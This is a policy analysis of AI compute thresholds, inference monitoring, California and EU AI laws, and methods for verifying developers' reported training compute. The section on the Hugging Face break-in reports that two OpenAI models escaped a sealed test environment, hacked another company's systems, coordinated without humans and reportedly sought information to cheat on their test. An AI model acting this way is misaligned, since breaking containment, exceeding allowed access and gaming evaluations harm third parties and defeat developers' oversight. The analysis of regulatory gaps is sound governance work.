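A budget in dollars would reflect what an attacker can afford, but prices vary widely between models. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, a simulated attack with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose parameters anyone can download. A limit in tokens avoids this problem but doesn't account for the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best score on a set of unfamiliar games was 62.7 percent with standard software and 99.9 percent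 with software that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. With the standard software, turning the reasoning setting from its maximum to none lowered the score to 35.2 percent and nearly doubled the cost, from about $26,000 to $50,000. A rule that specified only a budget would let the developer choose software that wastes it.

### Duties on whoever runs the model

A law could also require companies that run models at scale, including cloud companies that run other developers' models, to identify customers who use more than a set amount of inference, keep records and report suspicious use. Ansari rates 20 possible measures for governing inference, six of which concern monitoring.

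| Monitoring measure | What it records | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Tokens read and written in each request | Deployable now |
| Reasoning and cache accounting | Tokens spent on reasoning, and work saved by reusing earlier results | Deployable now |
| Location monitoring | The region that served a request | Deployable now |
| Account identity and request tracing | Which customer sent a request | Deployable now |
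| Workload classification | Which experts in a mixture-of-experts model a request activates | Two to three years away |
| Power and cost monitoring | Energy and cost of each request | Speculative |

Ansari rates 15 of the 20 measures as deployable now, meaning that at least one large provider already uses the underlying technology, often for billing. The rating doesn't mean that a regulator could trust the records. The location records, for example, show the region a provider assigned to a request but don't prove where the chips were. Ansari based the ratings mainly on companies' own documentation. A second person checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five.

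The measures work best when the provider cooperates and the user has modest resources. Ansari judges 17 of the 20 inadequate against a state that runs models on its own servers, and the other three only partly effective. Nobody monitors a downloaded model on a private machine, and The Decoder reports that downloadable models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months. A customer can also spread requests over many accounts. Linking those accounts would require closer monitoring of individual queries, which Ansari compares to communications surveillance.

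Even with honest records, heavy use is weak evidence of harm. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows with the time it would take a skilled person, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. An ordinary week-long programming job can therefore use far more tokens than a computer break-in, so a limit low enough to flag the break-in would also flag many software companies.

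Usage records would be more useful for supervising developers. The state laws' duties on internal use cover only frontier models, so a company can use enormous amounts of compute to run a below-threshold model internally without reporting anything. A regulator that required token records from such a company could at least see this. It could also use the records to set the token budget for capability tests, since a developer that uses 100 million tokens on a task internally could hardly justify testing the model with 2 million.

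## Setting the compute threshold and revising it

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which puts them below the threshold in the American state laws. Some of these models had nevertheless advanced the frontier of AI capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, explained that better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in model capabilities. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote the same day that outsiders often overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that many of the models had used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. According to a forum post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes post-training.

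### Which models fall below 10^26

Neither man gave figures for individual models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, points out in a reply to backslashN that the largest Claude models, in the Mythos and Fable series, may still have used more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that the models below the threshold are versions of Opus, a smaller series. He had earlier estimated that the first training run of the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 operations, which is at least three times too high if McCandlish's statement applies to those models. A regulator that relied on that estimate would have treated the Opus 4 models as covered by the regulation.

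The disclosure about compute covers only released models. Kaplan's charts also show three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index of benchmark results, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anthropic did not publish the training compute of any of the three unreleased models.

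California's SB 53 requires very little for models below the threshold. It encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving such models but doesn't oblige them to, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains. A company whose models all stayed below 10^26 FLOP would have no duties under the law. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than that much compute in one training run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research.

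He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use enormous amounts of it. SB 53 probably excludes compute used for experiments and synthetic data. The European Commission counts compute used for private synthetic data, so a Claude model could have a higher total in the EU than under SB 53.

The disclosure is much better evidence of progress in methods than of gaming. A developer that trimmed its training runs to escape the law would stop just under the threshold, and many of these models were far below it. Using less compute also saves money, regardless of the law. Anthropic published the information while asking for a lower threshold, which would be odd for a company that had arranged its training to avoid the current one. McCandlish said that the disclosure would put Anthropic at some competitive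 disadvantage, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

None of this rules out that some developer has trimmed a training run. Distillation could also explain part of the low counts. Nesov guesses that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5, whose training compute would not appear in Opus 4.8's total. If so, Anthropic would have had ordinary commercial reasons for using distillation.

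### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 had already put the state threshold in dispute. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Two of the models got out, exploited a security vulnerability and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that they were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on the test. OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the models had worked together through message boards, with no human involved.

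OpenAI made the incident public in July. It also informed the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. California's government considered the incident to be below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

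According to IT之家, McCandlish argues that the incident fell outside the law because the law relied on the 10^26 compute threshold alone. But there would have been another obstacle however much compute the models had used, because the statute requires developers to report only a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four parts.

| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | What happened in July 2026 |
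|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury | The models broke into another company's systems |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage) | Far less damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but the harm was to computer systems |
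| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the last part could plausibly apply. OpenAI could reply that its models broke through a security weakness and deceived nobody. The definition also excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. That exclusion seems a poor fit, because this test was designed to bring out hacking and the models attacked a real company, but OpenAI would not need it if there was no deception. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a page about her bill to strengthen SB 53, says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents had to be reported.

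The compute threshold may also have been an obstacle to reporting. If both models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, neither was a frontier model and no part of the definition could apply. But leading companies usually keep their training compute secret, and McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' figures. The narrow definition is therefore the better-supported explanation. Even with a threshold of 10^25, the incident would probably have gone unreported under the same definition.

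Legislators had narrowed the definition from an earlier version of the bill, limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this change among several made to meet opponents' concerns.

The EU's rules suited the case better, and Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI did have to report it there. The AI Act's compute threshold is ten times lower, so it was more likely to cover the models. Its definition of a serious incident also includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Signatories of the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, are expected to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

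Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable even in the EU. A developer could argue that it has no duty to report an incident involving only a model it has never put on the market. A break-in that did little damage would also be harder to classify as serious.

### How fast a fixed threshold loses coverage

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts AI models from different years on one capability scale. Most benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so a model from 2023 and one from 2025 may have no useful test in common. The researchers estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, which lets them compare models that never took the same tests. By comparing the training compute of models with similar capability, they estimate that methods become roughly six times more compute-efficient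 each year.

If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the compute needed after t years is

10^26 / g^t

The table compares a sixfold yearly gain with the older estimate of a doubling every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
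| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

At the faster rate, lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets only about 15 months of progress. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a little over 14 months before Anthropic's disclosure. By this estimate, results that took 10^26 operations when he signed took about 1.2 × 10^25 by the time of the disclosure.

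The sixfold figure is uncertain, and it depends on which models a researcher starts from. The developers of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods. Estimates that start from such models overstate how quickly the most efficient developers later progressed.

Gains may also be smaller for smaller training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. If real techniques behave like this, the first year in the table is more reliable than the third, when the same methods have to work in a much smaller run. A general score is also an imperfect guide to danger, because the compute needed for a particular hacking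 skill could fall faster or slower than that needed for an average benchmark result.

Nesov's guesses about Claude suggest that compute thresholds would lose coverage of the most capable models more slowly. He supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods have made training about three times more efficient. A developer would then still need about 10^26 operations to match it, which is the state threshold. He therefore argues that the disclosure damages compute-based rules less than it appears to, as long as the most dangerous capabilities appear only in the largest models.

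Before changing a compute threshold, a legislature has to decide what the law should cover. If it wants the law to keep applying to a given level of capability, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. If it wants to cover only the few most advanced models, the threshold may have to rise as companies build larger data centres. Harm to the public depends on the absolute level of capability, which favours a falling threshold. But defences improve too, and a capability that was alarming when one company had it may be manageable once software makers have used it to fix their products.

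### How many models a lower threshold would cover

The main practical objection to a lower threshold is that it would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. It also forecasts that the number of new models above a fixed threshold will grow every year, so the cost of supervision would keep rising even if the threshold were not lowered.

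These are running totals of models, and a regulator's workload depends more on the number of companies. A developer with ten covered models writes one safety framework and deals with one set of officials. The forecast also dates from April 2025, when researchers had to rely on outside estimates of training compute. If those estimates were as far off for other companies as they were for Anthropic, fewer models will cross both thresholds than Kumar and Manning expected. Better methods could lower the count further, because a company may use less compute if it can get the same result. The forecast would then overstate the regulator's work, but the law would also cover fewer of the models it was meant for.

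### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 with its threshold of 10^26, which it called a starting point. Since June 2026 it has asked for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. It has also been circulating a draft federal bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October 2026. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that 10^25 would catch start-ups.

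A training run of 10^25 operations costs $7 million to $10 million at the price Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated, and many start-ups can afford that. So the objection is a good one against a law that imposes heavy duties on everybody above 10^25, but it is much weaker against Anthropic's proposal, which concerns large developers. SB 53 already reserves its most demanding duties for large developers. If California lowered only the compute threshold, a small company with a $10 million model would have to publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents.

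Start-ups that sell their models in Europe already face a threshold of 10^25, with heavier duties and a broader definition of training compute. Lowering the American threshold would burden companies that sell only in the United States the most.

Sacks argues in part that rules small companies can't afford protect large ones. McCandlish answers that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it trains more efficiently and would see more of its models covered. That is plausible, but the added burden on Anthropic would be smaller than his answer suggests. Under SB 53, a developer can meet the transparency duty with a system card, the safety document that companies commonly publish with a new model, and Anthropic already publishes these. A rival that publishes nothing would have to change more.

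OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident, it asked California to strengthen the law. As Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, the request covered what companies must do but not which models the law should apply to. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It said its own improvements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could help OpenAI keep its lead, because competitors may lack the money and systems to meet them.

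The two companies' proposals address different gaps. Monitoring during development would have been relevant to the July incident, which happened before any release, but it helps only if the law covers the model. A threshold of 10^25 would cover more models, but their developers would still only have to report incidents that fit the narrow definition.

### Ways to revise the number

Heim and Koessler expected compute thresholds to need updating and recommended that regulators add other measures as the technology changes. The laws and proposals differ in who can change the threshold and how long a change takes.

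| Method | Example | Who changes the number | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | The state laws' 10^26 | The legislature | Loses coverage between amendments |
| Yearly review | SB 53's reports by the Department of Technology | The legislature, on advice | Advice has no legal effect |
| Number set by an agency | SB 1047 from 2027 | The agency | Other conditions in the statute can cancel the change |
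| Delegated act | Article 51 of the EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Takes months and invites lobbying |
| Relative threshold | Everything within a factor of ten of the largest run | Nobody; it moves by itself | Rises with the largest run, which may be secret |

A fixed threshold gives developers certainty when they plan a training run a year ahead, but it also lets them design runs to stay below it. From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations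 to meet opponents' concerns.

If the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature follows SB 53's timetable, the governor signs the change in the autumn and it takes effect in January 2028. At a sixfold yearly gain, a threshold that was right when recommended would be six times too high when it took effect. The legislature could allow for this by enacting the number it expects to need, though that would mean basing the law on a forecast.

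The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027. But a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and only the legislature could change that condition, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. At Clark's prices, $100 million buys between 1.0 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would therefore have covered hardly any more models, because almost every model below 10^26 would have failed the cost condition. A legislature that gives an agency this power has to check that the other conditions in the definition don't make it ineffective.

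Article 51 of the AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when that is necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a rule the Commission adopts under powers the legislature has given it. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend this by another three. If the compute a capability needs falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, so the delay matters less than in California. The Commission could also use this power to raise the threshold if it found itself supervising too many harmless models, and companies will probably ask for that.

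A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and their median forecast is 14 to 16 new covered models a year through 2028. But a model can lose coverage without becoming any less dangerous. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25. A company that plans a run of 10^26 is covered. If a competitor then trains a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26 and the first company's model is no longer covered. A regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run. Since companies keep these figures secret, it would need reports from every company that might have the largest run, including those whose runs turned out to be below the threshold.

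A relative threshold would also have worked poorly for the Claude models. It relies on the largest runs producing the most capable models, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that a developer with better methods can reach the frontier with much less compute.

A statute could instead lower its threshold on a fixed schedule unless the regulator suspended the next step. With a reduction of 2.5 times a year, 10^25 would become 4 × 10^24 after one year and 1.6 × 10^24 after two. Developers could plan around the schedule, and legislative deadlock couldn't delay it. But if the schedule had to match a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, the threshold would fall to 4.6 × 10^22 after three years. That is below the EU's indicative figure for any general-purpose model, and it would cover many university and start-up projects. A schedule can therefore keep a threshold useful for a few years at most, after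 which a law that aims at a fixed level of capability has to test for that capability.

### What AB 1 and SB 27 would change

On 18 November 2026, the office of the Governor of California published *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which recommends mandatory safety standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. It also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. On 7 December, California legislators introduced two bills that take up these recommendations.

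AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53 and lower its compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to *RTFB*, a commentary on both bills (Mowshowitz, 2026). Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would extend the law to more companies and to model development. The table's other entries for AB 1 come from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced the bill.

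| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Reportable incidents | Mostly those that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage | Also loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger |
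| Risk assessment | Follows the developer's own framework | Required before internal use and before release |

AB 1 changes both the compute threshold and the definition of an incident, which addresses both possible reasons SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. The lower threshold should also cover many of the Claude models that Anthropic described. It wouldn't cover those below 10^25, and "considerably less" than 10^26 is too vague to show how many there are.

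The new definition of a large developer covers well-funded laboratories with few customers and no longer covers high-revenue companies that occasionally train a large model on a modest research budget. A start-up that spent $10 million on one model would be far below the limit, so most of Sacks's objection no longer applies. Small developers would still have some duties under AB 1 and would have to meet the much shorter reporting deadlines. A company with 20 employees may find it harder to meet a 24-hour deadline than to produce the transparency report.

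On the ordinary timetable, AB 1 would take effect in January 2028, about 13 months after its introduction. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in December 2026 would then take about 1.4 × 10^24. The new threshold would therefore start out covering the largest models but missing some that are nearly as capable, roughly as the old one did when Anthropic published its disclosure. Unless the legislature gives an agency power to adjust the threshold, the same argument will recur within two years.

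SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, takes a different approach to compute. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the bill would limit the share of computing power that a frontier developer may use for AI research and development and set minimum spending on safety and security. A developer would have to wait before using a new model for AI research. The state could also limit how fast or how far capabilities advance, and change those limits over time. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, adds that the bill would impose transparency requirements on frontier developers.

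The share of compute that goes to research includes compute that a per-model threshold leaves out. If Kaplan is right that experiments matter more than the size of any single run, a limit on research compute would apply to the activity that drives progress. A company could not avoid the limit by splitting a training run or distilling one model into another, because all of that compute would count as research.

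But a company can get around a limit on research's share of its compute by increasing the total. Under a 30 percent cap, a company that uses 100 units of compute may use 30 for research. If it adds 50 units to serve customers, it may use 45 for research, an increase of half, without breaking the rule. The company could also classify some research as customer service or safety work, such as training a model on its conversations with users. An OpenAI employee known as Roon thinks AB 1 seems good but has mixed feelings about SB 27 because he worries about using fractional caps as a measure. Mowshowitz supports both bills but expects serious objections to SB 27's main provisions.

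The legislature begins its main work on 4 January 2027, and both bills may change a good deal before a vote. It will also have two other bills to consider: SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium, and SB 13, which Mowshowitz believes would build on AB 1.

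## Checking the figure a developer reports

Changing the threshold does not stop a developer from reporting the wrong number. Anthropic itself stated that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 FLOP, and outsiders could not have worked this out. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on figures that developers report, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

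### What an official can compare the figure with

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Model size, tokens, chips and hours for each run | Whether the developer, which keeps the logs, left anything out |
| Cloud companies' records | Types of chip, chip-hours, power and network use | Work on the developer's own chips or with another cloud company |
| Chip purchases | The most arithmetic the owner's chips could have done | Rented chips, and what each chip worked on |
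| Power use | Roughly how many chips ran, and for how long | Whether they were training a model |
| Published model details | Parameters and tokens, which give an estimate by formula | Anything the developer keeps secret |
| Staff reports | Runs or stages missing from the count | Whatever nobody is willing to report |

Cloud records are the easiest to get, because cloud companies already collect them for billing. Ansari also describes software that recognises AI training from patterns in power and network use, with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Chip purchases are a poor guide to some of the most important developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

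The chips could in principle count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they were built for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can get at them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic, saying that the amount and allocation of compute can be verified now or in the near future. That seems fair if the company cooperates. If it doesn't, the independent evidence (power, purchases, cloud records) relates only to a building or an account, and only the developer's own logs connect it to a particular model.

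### What the law lets a regulator demand

The EU has the strongest powers to check a developer's figure. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to send a notice within two weeks, with the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. But a developer that puts its model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, sends no notice. If the Commission learns of such a model in another way and finds that it presents systemic risks, it can designate the model itself. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, so a competitor or former employee can see which ones are missing.

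The Commission can also ask for records from developers below 10^25. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exceptions for open-source models, must document how it trained the model and give the documents to the AI Office on request. Annex XI of the AI Act requires the documents to cover compute, training time and energy consumption.

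Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. On a natural reading, that includes training logs, cloud invoices and electricity bills. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. However, the article applies only to the model's provider, so the Commission can use it to get the developer's copy of a cloud bill but not the cloud company's own records, which would be a better check.

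If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, with access to its source code and help from independent experts. Inspecting a model can reveal how many parameters it has, but not how many tokens the developer trained it on or how much synthetic data they generated and threw away.

The American state laws give regulators much less ability to check a developer's figure. SB 53 doesn't require even a covered developer to report its training compute, so California's Attorney General would have to open an investigation to get the figure. Illinois will require yearly audits, but a company that says it is below the threshold won't have an auditor.

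Reports from a developer's employees matter more where officials have few powers of their own. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a violation if they work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who run the training cluster know more about the compute count but may not meet that definition. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report breaches of the law. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to breaches of the act.

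### How outsiders estimate training compute

The best-known public estimates come from Epoch AI, whose *Estimation* describes how it makes them. If the developer has published a figure, Epoch AI uses that. Otherwise it prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and data, because estimating from hardware usually requires guessing the utilisation.

For ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model, the developer had disclosed only that training took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, which give a V100 a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, and 30 percent utilisation:

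2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

When details of the hardware are scarce too, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then reads off how much compute would normally produce the new model's score. For leading models of 2024, it used curves fitted to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

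This method overestimates compute when a developer's higher scores come from much better training techniques. That could be one reason public estimates for Anthropic were too high, as the company says they were. The method would also overestimate the compute used for a distilled student model, since the student's scores partly reflect the compute that went into its teacher.

Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence, and each label stands for a 90 percent range.

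| Label | Possible error | Range for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

The estimate for GPT-4 is in the last group because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI's central figure is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A factor of 31 either way gives a range of 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, from far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk to well above the American threshold.

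Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that, for almost all of the past year's leading models, researchers can't make even a crude estimate of training compute. She and her colleagues at Our World in Data, a research publisher, want companies to publish this figure, which the companies already know. That would be an improvement, though the figures would be comparable only if every company counted the same operations. Publishing a figure wouldn't prove it true, but it would give former staff and rival engineers something specific to dispute.

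### One cluster, two totals

Suppose an official knows that a company ran 30,000 H100 chips for 100 days and wants to know whether the run exceeded 10^26 operations. At a peak of 10^15 operations per second each, the chips could have performed up to 2.6 × 10^26 operations.

| Assumed utilisation | Total FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.5 × 10^25 | No |
| 30% | 7.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |

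The run crosses the threshold at about 39 percent utilisation, in the middle of the 30 to 50 percent that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs. So the official could know the number of chips and the exact dates without knowing whether the law applies. If the company trained in 8-bit numbers, the peak speed doubles and even 25 percent utilisation gives 1.3 × 10^26 operations.

Electricity bills would provide only partial evidence. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power draw by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 for the surrounding server equipment and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. At 700 watts per chip, this cluster would draw about 41 megawatts. A meter reading close to that would support the company's account of how many chips it ran, but would be little help in checking utilisation, because the formula assumes full power regardless of how much useful arithmetic the chips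 do.

The training logs could resolve this. If they show a model with 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 35 percent. The two records are then consistent, and the run is below the threshold. If the company instead reported 4 × 10^25 for the same cluster, the implied utilisation would be 15 percent. Some developers do get utilisation this low, and the Italian EngGPT2 model fell below 10 percent in its later stages. A low figure therefore justifies asking for the logs but does not prove the report false.

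### Auditing everything a company computes

Checking one run at a time can miss runs that the developer chooses not to show. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose auditing all of a company's computing. They want AI companies to slow down by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, and a company's claim to have done so would not be credible without an audit.

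Under this plan, a company keeps a database with an entry for every job its chips run. Each entry gives the type of chip, the hours used, the dates and who ran the job. Entries for research jobs also include the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs the research job started. For a model in use, the entry records the tokens and whether the output later goes into training. The company then sorts the jobs by purpose, using AI and human reviewers, and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In the plan's example, research on capabilities uses 64 percent of the compute and serving customers uses 19 percent.

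The published report would also describe about 30 projects that the company classed as unrelated to capabilities, picked at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. An outside auditor would check the report.

Dean and Larsen think this basic version would fail against a company determined to mislead. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even under significant pressure to cheat. No company has tried the scheme, so 6 percent is a design target. In the post announcing the plan, they say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

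They are particularly worried about companies using computers outside their own systems and labelling capability research as something else, because both kinds of cheating can happen without outright lying. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, similarly divides the auditor's job into confirming that the computing it can see was used as claimed and confirming that there is no other computing it can't see. The company's database doesn't help with the second task, for which an auditor would need records of chip purchases, cloud contracts and power use.

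An error of 6 percent would be excellent for a single training run, but the proposal measures a whole company's compute. A company running a million H100s for a year at 35 percent utilisation would use 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. If the audit missed 6 percent of that, it would miss 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for six training runs at the American threshold. The audit would therefore be much better suited to limiting the share of a company's compute used for capability research, such as the 15 percent cap considered in Larsen and Dean's post, than to enforcing a threshold for each model.

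For checking a model against a threshold, the database would be more useful than the published totals, because its links between jobs would let an auditor trace the synthetic data and practice runs behind the model. A developer near the threshold has the most reason to leave these out. Dean and Larsen would first have companies put the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, and later move it into financial reporting or a law with stronger penalties.

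### Training spread over many sites

Large data centres are hard to hide, because satellites can see them and they use enormous amounts of power. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from simulations that a developer could instead spread a training run over many small sites connected by ordinary internet lines. The run could exceed every existing compute threshold while each site stayed below any registration limit yet proposed, though it would be less efficient and cost more. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so the result for 10^26 FLOP extrapolates by a factor of about 200, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty at that scale.

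Splitting up a run doesn't reduce the compute that legally counts, so this would be concealment rather than a loophole. It is also more of a problem for future rules than for present ones, because no law now in force in the EU or the American states requires companies to register chip clusters, and a dishonest developer could simply under-report a run in a known data centre. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests his scenarios against a proposed treaty that would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

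He rates six countermeasures, four of which he recommends.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration of clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
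| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and every sale or disposal. It works well against scattered runs because they need more chips than concentrated ones. Chips could also confirm their location by answering coded signals from servers at known locations, since the delay in their replies limits how far away they can be. Most chips already in use can't do this, though, and an operator could combine them with newer ones.

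Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. Installing and maintaining equipment at hundreds of sites takes many people, and any of them might report a violation. Rahman bases his proposal on the US securities regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill to do the same for illegal exports of AI chips, and Rahman would extend the idea to unauthorised training runs.

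When registration depends only on a cluster's speed, a site can use older chips that have a lot of memory for their speed to hold a larger model without having to register. To close this gap, Rahman would also require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. He estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Ordinary research workstations would stay far below the limit.

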